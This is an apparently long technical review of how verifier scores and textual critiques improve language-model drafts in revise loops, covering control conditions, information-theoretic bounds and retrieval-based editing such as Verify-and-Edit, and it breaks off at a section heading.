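# Textual Verifier Feedback in Revise Loops as a Channel for External Knowledge

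## Scoring drafts and writing corrections

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token from probabilities that its trained weights compute from the text so far. Two runs on the same prompt may give different answers, and either may be wrong. A common remedy is to pair the model, called the *generator*, with a *verifier* that judges its drafts. The verifier may be a second model, the same model under another prompt, a compiler, a model with a search engine, or a person.

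A verifier can improve the final answer by scoring several finished drafts so that the system keeps the best one, or by adding a written correction to the generator's input for the next draft. The choice matters most when the verifier has access to information the generator lacks, such as a web page or a program's output.

### Scores and critiques

In the simpler arrangement, the verifier gives each draft a *scalar score*, a single number with no explanation. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) drew 100 solutions from a generator for each of several thousand school maths problems and labelled each solution by whether it reached the correct final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier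 scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. This is *best-of-N reranking*, with N equal to 100. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training such verifiers, calls the same procedure best-of-k. The generator never receives the scores, because it writes every draft from the same prompt and the verifier scores only finished drafts.

The other arrangement sends text back. A *critique* is text from the verifier that identifies what is wrong with a draft, or what would be right. In a *revise loop* the generator writes a draft, the verifier writes a critique, and the generator writes a new draft with the critique in its context, meaning the text on which it conditions its output. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, express the step as drawing the next draft from the distribution

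P( yᵢ₊₁ | prompt, x, yᵢ, cᵢ )

where x is the question, yᵢ the current draft and cᵢ the critique of it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The critique can affect the next draft only by standing in front of it. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping rule: in *CRITIC*, when a critique finds the draft correct or when the system has used up a set number of rounds.

Many verifiers fall between these two. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ranks the forms of a verdict by how much information they carry, from a binary right-or-wrong through a score and a ranking to text. The form does not depend on the verifier's sources, so a verifier may consult an encyclopedia and still output only a number.

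*External knowledge* is information that enters the loop from outside the generator's weights and the original prompt, such as a retrieved page or the output of a test run. A generator's second opinion on its own draft does not count, however confident its wording. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction between internal feedback, which comes from the model's own parameters, and external feedback, which comes from people, other models, tools and knowledge sources.

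A sufficiently careful generator could in principle work out some external knowledge for itself, such as a compiler's error message, which follows from the program and the rules of the language. It could not work out other knowledge, such as which club a footballer played for, from first principles. External knowledge can also be false. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a system that searches the web for evidence about a finished passage and edits the passage where the two disagree. They mostly avoid calling this fact-checking, because a sentence may agree with its source while the source is mistaken.

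### One false claim, two routes

*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example simple enough to follow through both arrangements. A language model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, and in one sentence it states that John Nyskohus played for the Norwegian football team Odd Grenland. This is plausible but wrong. Nyskohus was an Australian forward who played for Adelaide City.

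Suppose a scorer gives this draft 0.1 out of 1. The system can then generate more drafts, say seven. If one of them names the right club, Adelaide City, and the scorer gives it the highest score, the system returns it and the error is corrected. If all eight drafts name wrong clubs, the system still returns one of them, because reranking has to return something. This would happen even if the scorer had Nyskohus's full career record, because it could only use the record to give each wrong draft a low score. The right club has to come from the generator, which limits how much external knowledge the system can add by choosing among drafts.

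On the second route, a model turns the doubtful sentence into a question, "What team did John Nyskohus play for?" A retrieval system finds a passage stating that he played for Adelaide City. The model rewrites the sentence to agree with the passage and answers the original question again from the edited reasoning. (The full procedure also tests which answers need editing.) The generator may have had almost no chance of producing the words "Adelaide City" on its own, but they are now in the context and it only has to copy them.

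It may still fail to do so and leave the old club in place, even with the passage directly above. *Uptake* is the extent to which a revision acts on a correct critique. *Answer leakage* occurs when a critique states the answer or makes it trivial to read off. If the original question had been which club Nyskohus played for, the passage would have contained the answer, and a correct revision would show little more than an ability to copy. Leakage is harmless for someone who only wants the right club, but it matters in an experiment that measures whether a generator can reason from criticism.

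### Why a before-and-after score misleads

The correction in the Nyskohus case fairly obviously came from the message, which contains the name of the club. Across a thousand questions, the source of the corrections is not obvious, because the usual evidence for a revise loop is the accuracy of first drafts and of final drafts, and several quite different processes can produce the gap between them.

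Suppose a generator gets each draft right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A *sound verifier*, which never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, stops the process at the first right draft, with a limit of three drafts. The system ends with a right answer with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An experimenter who compares first drafts with final answers will record a gain of about 36 percentage points. If the system also supplied a critique before each new draft, the experimenter would probably credit the critique, even though the gain would have been the same without it.

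An improvement can have three sources. The *retry effect* comes from giving the generator another attempt. The *selection effect* comes from the verifier choosing among drafts or deciding when to stop. The *content effect* is the part that disappears when the experimenter removes or replaces the critique's specific content, and only this part can show that external knowledge passed through the text.

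The effects of retrying and selection are hard to separate. If the system in the example ignores the verifier and always returns the third draft, accuracy falls back to 30 percent. Extra attempts from the same prompt don't improve accuracy, on average, unless something selects the good ones. The stopping rule has a similar influence on revision. A reviser that corrects a fifth of wrong drafts and spoils a fifth of right ones would lower accuracy from 60 to 56 percent if it revised every draft. The same reviser would raise accuracy to 68 percent if a sound verifier let it revise only the wrong drafts.

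### The comparisons that separate the effects

Each source of improvement needs its own control, a condition that keeps everything except the ingredient in question.

| Condition | Text in front of the next draft | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling at equal budget | The original prompt alone | A single draft | Retry and selection together |
| Binary feedback | The failed draft and a notice that it was wrong | Resampling | The effect of showing the failure |
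| Placebo feedback | The failed draft and a critique-like text with no information about it | Binary feedback | The effect of length and format |
| Real critique | The failed draft and its own critique | Placebo feedback | Content |
| Tool removed | The failed draft and a critique written from the model's memory | Real critique | What the tool brought in |

For the Nyskohus draft, *binary feedback* would be only the message that the answer is wrong. *Placebo feedback* might be a retrieved passage of the same length about another player. Without the tool, the model would write its own "evidence" about Nyskohus's career, quite possibly mentioning Odd Grenland again.

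Resampling is a fair baseline only if the retries involve some randomness, and the same amount in every condition. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, points out that a generator that always picks the most probable token will return an identical program on every attempt, so resampling does nothing and any alternative looks good by comparison. "Equal budget" is also ambiguous. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, equalises the amount of text the generator may write but not the length of its prompts, which are longer when they include a failed program and its errors. An experimenter who only counts attempts ignores this difference in prompt length.

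Moving from resampling to binary feedback changes several things at once. Li and Li (2026) study formal theorem proving in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They divide a repair prompt into an instruction to produce a correct proof, a notice that the last attempt failed, the failed attempt, and the proof checker's error message, and they add or withhold these in different combinations. Terminology also varies between studies. Verma's "placebo" is binary feedback, since it consists of the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, with no further detail.

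A true placebo is difficult to build because it has to resemble a critique closely without helping. Li and Li use the error message from a different problem, either picked at random or matched for error type and rough length. İşcan keeps the failed code, the template and the number of bullet points, but replaces the facts from the test run with generic ones. İşcan acknowledges that the exact length and vocabulary still differ. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that call software tools, the placebo is a different failed call and the error message it produced. That call shares most of its tokens with the one under test, so the placebo still contains part of what the experiment tries to remove.

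Gou and colleagues ran the tool-removal control in *CRITIC* by removing the search engine, keeping the prompts unchanged and having the model generate the evidence itself. This is the most direct test of whether outside information matters, but it does not isolate the content effect, because a critique in *CRITIC* also determines when the loop stops. Removing the search engine changes both the facts in the critiques and the drafts on which the loop stops, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

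Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also object to how the first draft is produced. *RARR* uses web search to correct a passage but not to write it, although a generator could have had the search results from the start. Kamoi and colleagues consider this design reasonable for comparing the final output with other methods, but unfair as evidence that correction improves on the best first draft available. The Nyskohus case lacks a comparison with a generator that has the Adelaide City passage before it writes.

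### The oracle setting and pass@k

Some experiments use an *oracle setting*, in which the system uses the known correct answer instead of a verifier to choose which drafts to revise or keep. Gou and colleagues report one version of *CRITIC* that revises every draft and a separately marked version that revises only the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. The setting also makes a loop look better than it is, as the 56 and 68 percent example shows, because the system never revises a correct draft and so can't make it wrong.

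Oracle information distorts a comparison less when every condition gets the same amount. Li and Li start only from failed proofs, and İşcan starts only from problems where eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests, so scores can only rise from zero. But resampling starts from the same failures as repair, so the difference between them is informative even where the rise from zero isn't.

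The standard measure for repeated attempts has an oracle built into it. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass the tests. They then compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

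and average over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sized handfuls that contain no correct program. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, the result is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 0.49 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Chen and colleagues also note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle with access to the tests pick the best of k samples. When a sound verifier is available in use, as with a proof checker, pass@k is a realistic measure of the system's performance. For a question about a footballer, it is an upper bound that an imperfect scorer may not reach. The formula also assumes that the n drafts are independent, which successive drafts in a revise loop are not. To get the equivalent figure for a loop, an experimenter has to run the whole loop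 repeatedly and count how often it succeeds within k attempts.

### From scorers to controlled studies

Trained scorers came first, in work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. Retrieve-then-edit systems followed, with *RARR* in October 2022 and *Verify-and-Edit* in 2023. *CRITIC* extended the idea to code interpreters and other tools, also in 2023. That same year, Huang and colleagues questioned the measurements and asked for comparisons at equal compute and without oracle labels. In February 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati took a loop with a sound verifier and reduced its critiques in stages, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They cut the critiques down to a statement that the previous answer was wrong, and finally just asked the original question again.

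Most of the placebo-controlled studies date from 2026. İşcan and Verma published theirs in June and July, using code models of at most seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Li and Li published a study of theorem provers in October, one of them a 27-billion-parameter general model. In November, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) applied resampling, placebo and mismatched-feedback controls to models that write control programs for robots.

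## How much a choice among drafts can convey, and how much a message can

In the Nyskohus example, reranking could return only a club the generator had already named, whereas a retrieved passage could supply one it had not. Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The *entropy* H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is, roughly, the average number of bits that an ideal code takes to state its value. If X has at most N possible values, H(X) is at most log₂ N. H(X | Y) is the entropy that X still has for someone who knows Y. The *mutual information* between the two,

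I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

is the amount that Y reveals about X on average.

### What the choice itself conveys

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a bound on selection. They wrote it for choosing among trained copies of a model, but the proof works for any fixed set of candidates, drafts included. Let C = (C₁, …, C_N) be the N drafts and K the number of the draft that the verifier picks, so that C_K is the winner. Let V be the verifier, which they treat as random because an outsider doesn't know which answers it would accept. Then

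I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N.

The left-hand side is how much someone who has already read all N drafts learns about the verifier from the winning draft. The first inequality holds because anyone who has the drafts and the number K can look up the winner, so the winner can't give more information than K does. The second holds because I(V; K | C) equals H(K | C) − H(K | C, V), and entropy is never negative. The third holds because K has at most N values.

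A choice among 8 drafts conveys at most 3 bits, and a choice among 64 at most 6. This limit holds however much the verifier knows, because its only output is which draft it picks.

If the N drafts are fixed independently of the verifier, the winning draft alone carries at most log₂ N bits about the verifier. In a revise loop, the second draft depends on the verifier's critique of the first, so the drafts themselves can carry information from the verifier, and this version of the bound no longer applies.

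### The right draft has to exist

A second limit on selection concerns the generator. Let p be the probability that a single draft is right. N independent drafts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so even a perfect verifier succeeds with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This is pass@k again, in terms of p and with N in place of k.

Suppose a generator answers a question about a date correctly with probability 1 in 10,000. With 64 independent drafts, the system succeeds about 0.64 percent of the time. It needs about 6,900 drafts for a 50 percent chance of success and about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Correlation between drafts can't raise the chance for 64 drafts above 0.64 percent, because the chance that at least one of N drafts is right never exceeds N × p, where p is the chance that a single draft is right.

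Now suppose a search engine finds a sentence that names the date. Learning that something of probability p is true supplies −log₂ p bits, so if the date had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sentence supplies log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, though generators don't always use what they are given. Each extra bit doubles the number of drafts that selection needs. If the date had a probability of one in a million, a sentence of the same length would supply about 19.9 bits, while selection would need about 693,000 drafts for even odds of finding the date.

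Average accuracy can hide how many questions a generator never answers correctly. Suppose a generator is right 60 percent of the time on half of its questions and never on the rest. Its average accuracy is 30 percent. If that average applied to every question, the chance of getting at least one correct draft in ten would be 97 percent. The true figure is about 50 percent, and more drafts cannot raise it above that.

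### What the bit count leaves out

A choice among drafts can greatly improve the output even if it conveys few bits. Mao and colleagues point out that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Their bound of log₂ N bits covers only the choice among N drafts, so a system that passes every draft's full score back to the generator can convey more.

Feedback can also carry several bits and still be of little use to the generator. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on stepwise language feedback for reasoning, applies the same kind of bound to rewards: a right-or-wrong reward has an entropy of at most one bit, so it can convey no more than that about the correct reasoning steps. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, but drafts with entirely different mistakes can get the same score, and a generator that receives "37" has no code for translating it into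 a date or a faulty line.

Rejections do add up, and the more surprising a rejection is, the more information it adds. A verdict of right or wrong conveys a full bit on average only when both are equally likely beforehand. If a draft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, even a perfect verdict conveys only about 0.0015 bits on average, because "wrong" was almost certain anyway. A generator that tries 10,000 equally likely dates one at a time, without repeating any, will need about 5,000 attempts on average to find the right one if it is told only "right" or "wrong". Replies of "too early" or "too late" don't name the date either, but they let the generator halve the remaining range each time and find the date within 14 attempts.

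### Verdicts that are sometimes wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a verifier that makes no mistakes. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares error-prone verdicts with the results of running code. In its system, three copies of a language model propose solutions, an executor runs them, a reviewer writes an assessment of each, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Let Q be 1 if a draft is correct and 0 if it isn't. Write e for the execution result and σ for a language model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The verdict has two error rates: α is the chance that it passes a wrong draft, and β the chance that it fails a right one. Yang and colleagues prove that

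I(Q; e) = H(Q) and I(Q; σ) < H(Q),

the first when execution is deterministic and settles whether the draft is correct, the second when α and β are both above zero (and below one). The execution result leaves no doubt about Q, so H(Q | e) is zero. After an error-prone verdict, right and wrong both remain possible, so some entropy is left.

In their example, 40 percent of drafts are right, so H(Q) is about 0.971 bits. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, a draft the model calls correct is right 85 percent of the time, and one it calls incorrect is right 10 percent of the time. The average entropy left is 0.525 bits, so the verdict has conveyed 0.446 bits, or 46 percent of what execution would convey.

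The result for execution is nearly true by definition. For code, Yang and colleagues define a correct draft as one that runs without error and passes every test, so the test results always settle Q. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover a program that passes a thin set of tests but is still wrong. They also rank a specialised model-based checker between plain textual criticism and execution. The checker can't beat execution, because no feedback can convey more than H(Q) about Q. They expect such checkers to outperform plain criticism but don't prove it.

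A bigger restriction is that the model reduces textual feedback to a verdict. Both quantities measure information about Q, whether this draft is right, so a review that states the correct answer counts for no more than one that only gives the verdict. The proposition therefore can't show that execution results are more informative than text in general. In the example of 10,000 equally likely dates, if a reference work gives the right date nine times in ten and a random wrong one otherwise, its statement carries about 11.5 bits about the date, compared with 0.0015 bits for a flawless verdict on one guess.

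Yang and colleagues also give a bound on how well a system picks out a correct draft when there is one. If m reviewers each err independently with probability ε, the success rate is at least 1 − εᵐ. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, reviewers with the execution results still misjudged 5.8 percent of drafts. Two such reviewers should give a success rate of at least 99.7 percent, but the measured figure is about 86 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the default system has only one reviewer. But going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy only from 84.6 to 85.8 percent and used about 2.6 times the tokens. Reviewers that are copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes. The slightly negative correlation of −0.15 that Yang and colleagues measured was between the successes of proposers, and they describe their bound as a best-case trend.

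They found that in 5.5 percent of the system's correct MBPP answers, all the initial proposals had failed and the synthesiser still produced a working program with the help of the reviewers' hints. A verifier choosing among the proposals would have solved none of those problems. However, the synthesiser also had up to three further attempts, and without a placebo condition it's unclear how many of these successes were due to the hints.

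### A formal model of learning from language feedback

Feedback such as "too early" can be measured by the possibilities it excludes. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. An agent repeatedly takes an action, such as writing a draft, and receives text in return. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A *hypothesis* describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action, and the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The agent's *regret* is the reward of the best action minus the expected reward of the action the agent takes, summed over all rounds.

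The agent learns by ruling out hypotheses with a *hypothesis verifier*, which takes an action a, the feedback o and a hypothesis η, and returns a penalty ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0 means that the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Despite its name, the verifier doesn't judge drafts. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the reply is "match", that rules out the first hypothesis but not the other two.

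The theory needs three assumptions:

- The agent can work out what reward any action would earn under any given hypothesis.
- It has access to the penalty ℓ, which amounts to being able to interpret the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased: averaged over the possible replies, no hypothesis gets a lower penalty than the true one.

Feedback may therefore contain random errors but must not consistently favor a falsehood. An out-of-date encyclopedia could violate the third assumption. The second is also hard for real generators to meet, because they struggle to incorporate feedback fully, as *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports.

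Their measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. Suppose the agent has tried actions a₁, …, aₙ. A further action a is independent of them if there are two hypotheses, η and η′, that the earlier feedback can't separate but that disagree about the reward of a:

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², yet |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

Here O is the feedback that η′ would produce for action aᵢ, E is the average over that feedback, and ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. r_η(a) is the reward of a under η, and ε is a tolerance. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of all those before it, at some tolerance of ε or more. Roughly, it counts how many attempts in a row can leave the agent uncertain about the next one.

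Their main example is a chain of L reasoning steps, each with |S| options, that earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. Four steps with ten options each make 10,000 possible chains, the same as the number of dates.

| Feedback | Dimension, up to a constant | Ten options, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | \|S\|ᴸ | 10,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 40 |
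| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

Feedback that locates the first error lets the agent solve one step at a time, though it still has to guess within each step. If the feedback also corrects the error, the agent no longer has to guess. In another of their examples, the target is a string of L zeros and ones. An agent that learns only whether the whole string is right may need on the order of 2ᴸ guesses. If the feedback marks each digit right or wrong, the agent can work out the whole string after one guess.

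Xu and colleagues also prove that rich feedback is no harder to learn from than reward, provided that the hypothesis verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that differ in reward. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that roughly fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest achievable reward. Over T rounds, its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the hypothesis space. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero when the dimension is finite. If the hypothesis verifier can be systematically wrong by up to Δ, the bound gains a term of order T√Δ and no longer guarantees this.

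These are upper bounds, and they can be loose. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though the agent can finish on its next turn. Random text also has an infinite dimension, so the measure can fail to distinguish a useless message from one that gives the answer. Xu and colleagues leave a matching lower bound as an open problem. In their experiments, HELiX, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outscored a baseline that followed a single line of reasoning per move at Battleship and Minesweeper. This supports the algorithm, but the table's ranking of feedback types rests on the proofs.

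### Critics with no outside source

A critique can't contain more information about a fact than the material the critic draws on. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Here X is a fact about the world, Y is the material, and Z is the critique. If the critic has no search engine or other outside source, Y is just its weights and prompt, so even a ten-page critique can't contain more information about the fact than they do.

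If the critic is the same model as the generator with a different prompt, its critique adds no knowledge of the world that the generator lacks. A different model may have learned different facts, so its critique can give the generator external knowledge from the critic's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that self-criticism can't identify what is missing when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

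Self-criticism can still be useful. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that more computation can improve access to the information in the inputs without raising the limit on that information. The inequality doesn't distinguish between methods that all operate below that limit.

The ceiling hardly matters in mathematics. Mao and colleagues observe that if a problem X has a single answer Y, then H(Y | X) = 0, because the question already determines the answer. The difficulty is extracting it. They therefore use *predictive V-information*, which counts only the information that a restricted family of predictors can use and, unlike mutual information, can increase through computation. The data processing inequality thus seriously limits a self-critic that never learned Nyskohus's club, but hardly limits one that made an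 arithmetic error.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model in a closed loop for 15 rounds, using questions it had generated and its own most frequent answers as labels. Accuracy on held-out maths problems rose until round 4 and later declined. The early rise is consistent with the model getting better at accessing knowledge it already had. The inequality doesn't predict the decline, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model repeatedly fitting samples it could already produce.

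### Informing and eliciting

A critique *informs* the generator when it supplies something that isn't in the generator's weights or prompt, and *elicits* when it gets the generator to use something it already has. For example, "The club was Adelaide City" may inform, because the generator may not have had that fact, but "Check the club again" can only elicit, because it doesn't name the right club.

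Eliciting can have large effects, at least in training. Mao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems and decided by coin flip whether to reward each answer, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. From one checkpoint with 13.5 percent accuracy, eight runs gained 26.8 percentage points on average. Four of them reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the other four averaged less than 22. A single bit is enough to distinguish a good run from a bad one, a difference of nearly 40 points here. The prompt also mattered. From a later checkpoint at 20.5 percent, with random tokens in place of the questions, the best run reached 68.5 percent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run rose above 23 percent with random tokens alone. The effect was erratic across twelve checkpoints, with average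 changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) has evidence closer to a revise loop. A trained model was asked to revise its answers to questions it had failed on all four attempts, using different kinds of critique. Even a critique that gave only a right-or-wrong label led to some correct revisions. Every draft was wrong, so every label was the same and contained nothing specific to the draft. This looks like elicitation, but it could also be luck. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly fails four times in a row about 66 percent of the time, and its fifth attempt still has a 10 percent chance. A control that resamples answers without any critique would distinguish the two explanations.

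Accuracy alone can't distinguish informing from eliciting, because both raise it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem in training. It counts the bits needed to encode a dataset while the model is still learning from it, then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same data. The difference measures how much predictive information the model's parameters absorbed, and the paper uses it to separate teaching a new capability from eliciting a latent one.

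In a revise loop the weights don't change, so the test has to change the messages. An experimenter could first estimate how often the generator gives the right answer without a critique. A low rate, such as the 1 in 10,000 in the date example, isn't conclusive because it applies to only one prompt, and the generator may know the date but fail to produce it with that wording. The experimenter would then try other prompts that contain no relevant facts, such as a request to recall the surrounding events first. If the generator gives the date in response to those, the knowledge was in the weights.

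A more decisive test is to change the message, for example by replacing the date in the retrieved sentence with a false one and leaving everything else alone. If the generator writes the false date, it got its answer from the message. If it writes the true date, the answer came from its weights, and the message at most prompted the recall. Invented people and events allow a similar test, since the weights can hold no facts about them and a correct answer has to come from the text.

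## Correcting reasoning with retrieved evidence

Zhao and colleagues ran Verify-and-Edit, the method behind the Nyskohus example, with several different sources of evidence, so their comparison comes fairly close to changing only the message.

### The procedure

The generator was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. The model writes five chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer, with enough randomness that they can differ.
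2. The system measures how strongly the five chains agree. If support for the leading answer reaches a majority, three out of five, the system returns that answer unedited. Otherwise it treats the question as uncertain and sends the chain behind the leading answer for editing. This happens about 40 percent of the time.
3. For each sentence in that chain, the model writes a question that would verify it.
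4. A retrieval system searches for text that answers the verifying question, and in most versions a ranking model keeps the three closest sentences.
5. The model answers the verifying question from the retrieved text. Its answer replaces the original sentence.
6. The model answers the original question again, using the edited chain.

The retrieved text isn't added directly to the chain, because passages tend to be long and full of irrelevant detail. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that chains with false facts usually had sound logic. The verifying questions keep that logic, and the retrieved text supplies the facts.

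In one of their examples, the question is how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* has written. The draft correctly named the writer as Tony Robinson but gave the number as seven. A Google search found a sentence with the number 16, and the revised answer was 16. This looks like a clear case of external knowledge reaching the answer through text.

In another of their examples, it is less clear that retrieval was needed. The question asks which brand's comic character inspired a song on the band Suicide's 1977 album. The draft described the song as being about "the Marvel Comics character Spider-Man" and answered "Spider-Man", which is a character, not a brand. Retrieval changed the character to Ghost Rider, and the second answer, "Marvel Comics", was correct. But the words "Marvel Comics" were already in the draft, so the model might have corrected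 its answer on a second reading without any search.

### Searching with a question or with the claim

Zhao and colleagues search with a verifying question instead of the doubtful sentence itself, because a false sentence contains false search terms. Suppose the original question asks for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the draft says that this president was John Kennedy. Searching for that sentence, or for a badly chosen question such as "When is John Kennedy's birthday?", will probably return pages about Kennedy. The prompt for writing verifying questions therefore includes the original question as well as the doubtful sentence, with the aim of producing "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?", which leaves out the wrong name.

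Gao and colleagues tested this choice in RARR, their system for editing finished passages. They used an automatic entailment model to score how well the retrieved evidence supported each passage's sentences. The passages were answers to factual questions written by Google's PaLM model. Searching with generated questions raised the score from 45.6 before editing to 54.9 after it, compared with 49.1 to 52.1 for searching with the passage's own sentences and 45.4 to 47.2 for searching with the whole passage. The sentence searches started higher and gained less than the question searches, as one would expect if searching for a claim tends to find text that agrees with it. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches. The sentence search found an article repeating this, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article stating that South Carolina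 had overtaken California.

Later work favors searching with statements from the draft over searching with generated questions. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) split a draft into short statements of one fact each, replace pronouns with names, and use the statements as search queries. They object that generated questions can miss facts or drift off topic, for example by asking for the height of Mount Rainier when the draft is about how dangerous it is. With GPT-3.5 on factual questions, searching with generated questions instead of statements lowered a combined score for the evidence from 0.714 to 0.602.

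This doesn't settle the matter, because the score is higher when the evidence supports the draft. A search biased towards agreement would therefore score well even if the draft were false. Also, the part of the score that measures how much of the text has support rose only from 0.665 to 0.681 after editing, so nearly all of the advantage over RARR (0.556 after editing) was there before the system corrected anything. Statement searches may well be better for finding citations, but the peach example still seems to me a good reason to ask a neutral question when looking for errors.

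### One loop with different sources

Zhao and colleagues tested Verify-and-Edit on three datasets. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop require combining several facts, and they are scored by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference. In Fever, the model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

| Source of evidence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihop | Fever |
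|---|---|---|---|
| None (five chains, no editing) | 31.2 | 27.7 | 52.0 |
| Wikipedia search | 35.7 | 33.1 | 53.6 |
| DrQA, an older retrieval system | 36.0 | 31.1 | 53.3 |
| Google search | 37.7 | 33.6 | 53.9 |
| The dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 | – |

The most useful result here is the gap on HotpotQA, where the dataset's paragraphs led to a score 21.1 points higher than Wikipedia search did. The system chooses which chains to edit before it retrieves anything, and it generates one new answer per edited question whatever the source. The difference must therefore come from the content of the retrieved text, rather than from selection or retrying.

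This condition is also a best case, which Zhao and colleagues describe as similar to an oracle and as an upper bound for a good retrieval system. For each HotpotQA question, the test set's creators kept two paragraphs that support the answer and two decoys, and cut them down to the relevant sentences. The gap therefore reflects both having the right facts and having them in a short, clean form.

If the 40 percent editing rate holds for HotpotQA, the 25.6-point gain from the dataset's paragraphs means that editing corrected a net 64 percent of the questions it was applied to. With Google, the figure would be 16 percent. The generator can evidently use good evidence, so in the ordinary conditions, finding that evidence was probably a much bigger obstacle than using it.

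The gains of 4.5 to 6.5 points from the open sources are harder to interpret. Editing involves rewriting the chain and answering again, and the Suicide example suggests that this can help by itself. A placebo run would measure how much it helps. The differences among the three open sources are also too small to rank them, since the two points between Wikipedia and Google amount to about five of the 250 test questions.

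On 2WikiMultihop, using the dataset's paragraphs instead of Google results added only 3.6 points, so the large gap on HotpotQA is not good evidence of what better retrieval typically achieves. On Fever, the gains were 1.3 to 1.9 points. Fever has only three labels, so a correct answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, and a model has a fair chance of finding it without help. Zhao and colleagues had expected a smaller gain there because the claims need less multi-step reasoning.

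Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, later kept the evidence fixed and instead changed which drafts the system edits. They ran Verify-and-Edit with GPT-4 and the datasets' own paragraphs. They noticed that reasoning chains can agree on a wrong answer. In one case, four of the five chains wrongly gave an actor's nationality as American while disagreeing about who the actor was. Their new rule for choosing drafts therefore averages the agreement among the answers with a measure of how far the reasoning in each chain supports or contradicts the others. It raised accuracy by 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.8 on 2WikiMultihop.

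Choosing better drafts to edit clearly helps, but much less than changing the evidence, which made a difference of 21.1 points on HotpotQA. This comparison is rough because the generators differ. Among GPT-4's HotpotQA answers, the new rule caught 68 wrong ones that the agreement rule had missed, but it also flagged 53 correct ones that the agreement rule had accepted.

### The same paragraphs used only for scoring

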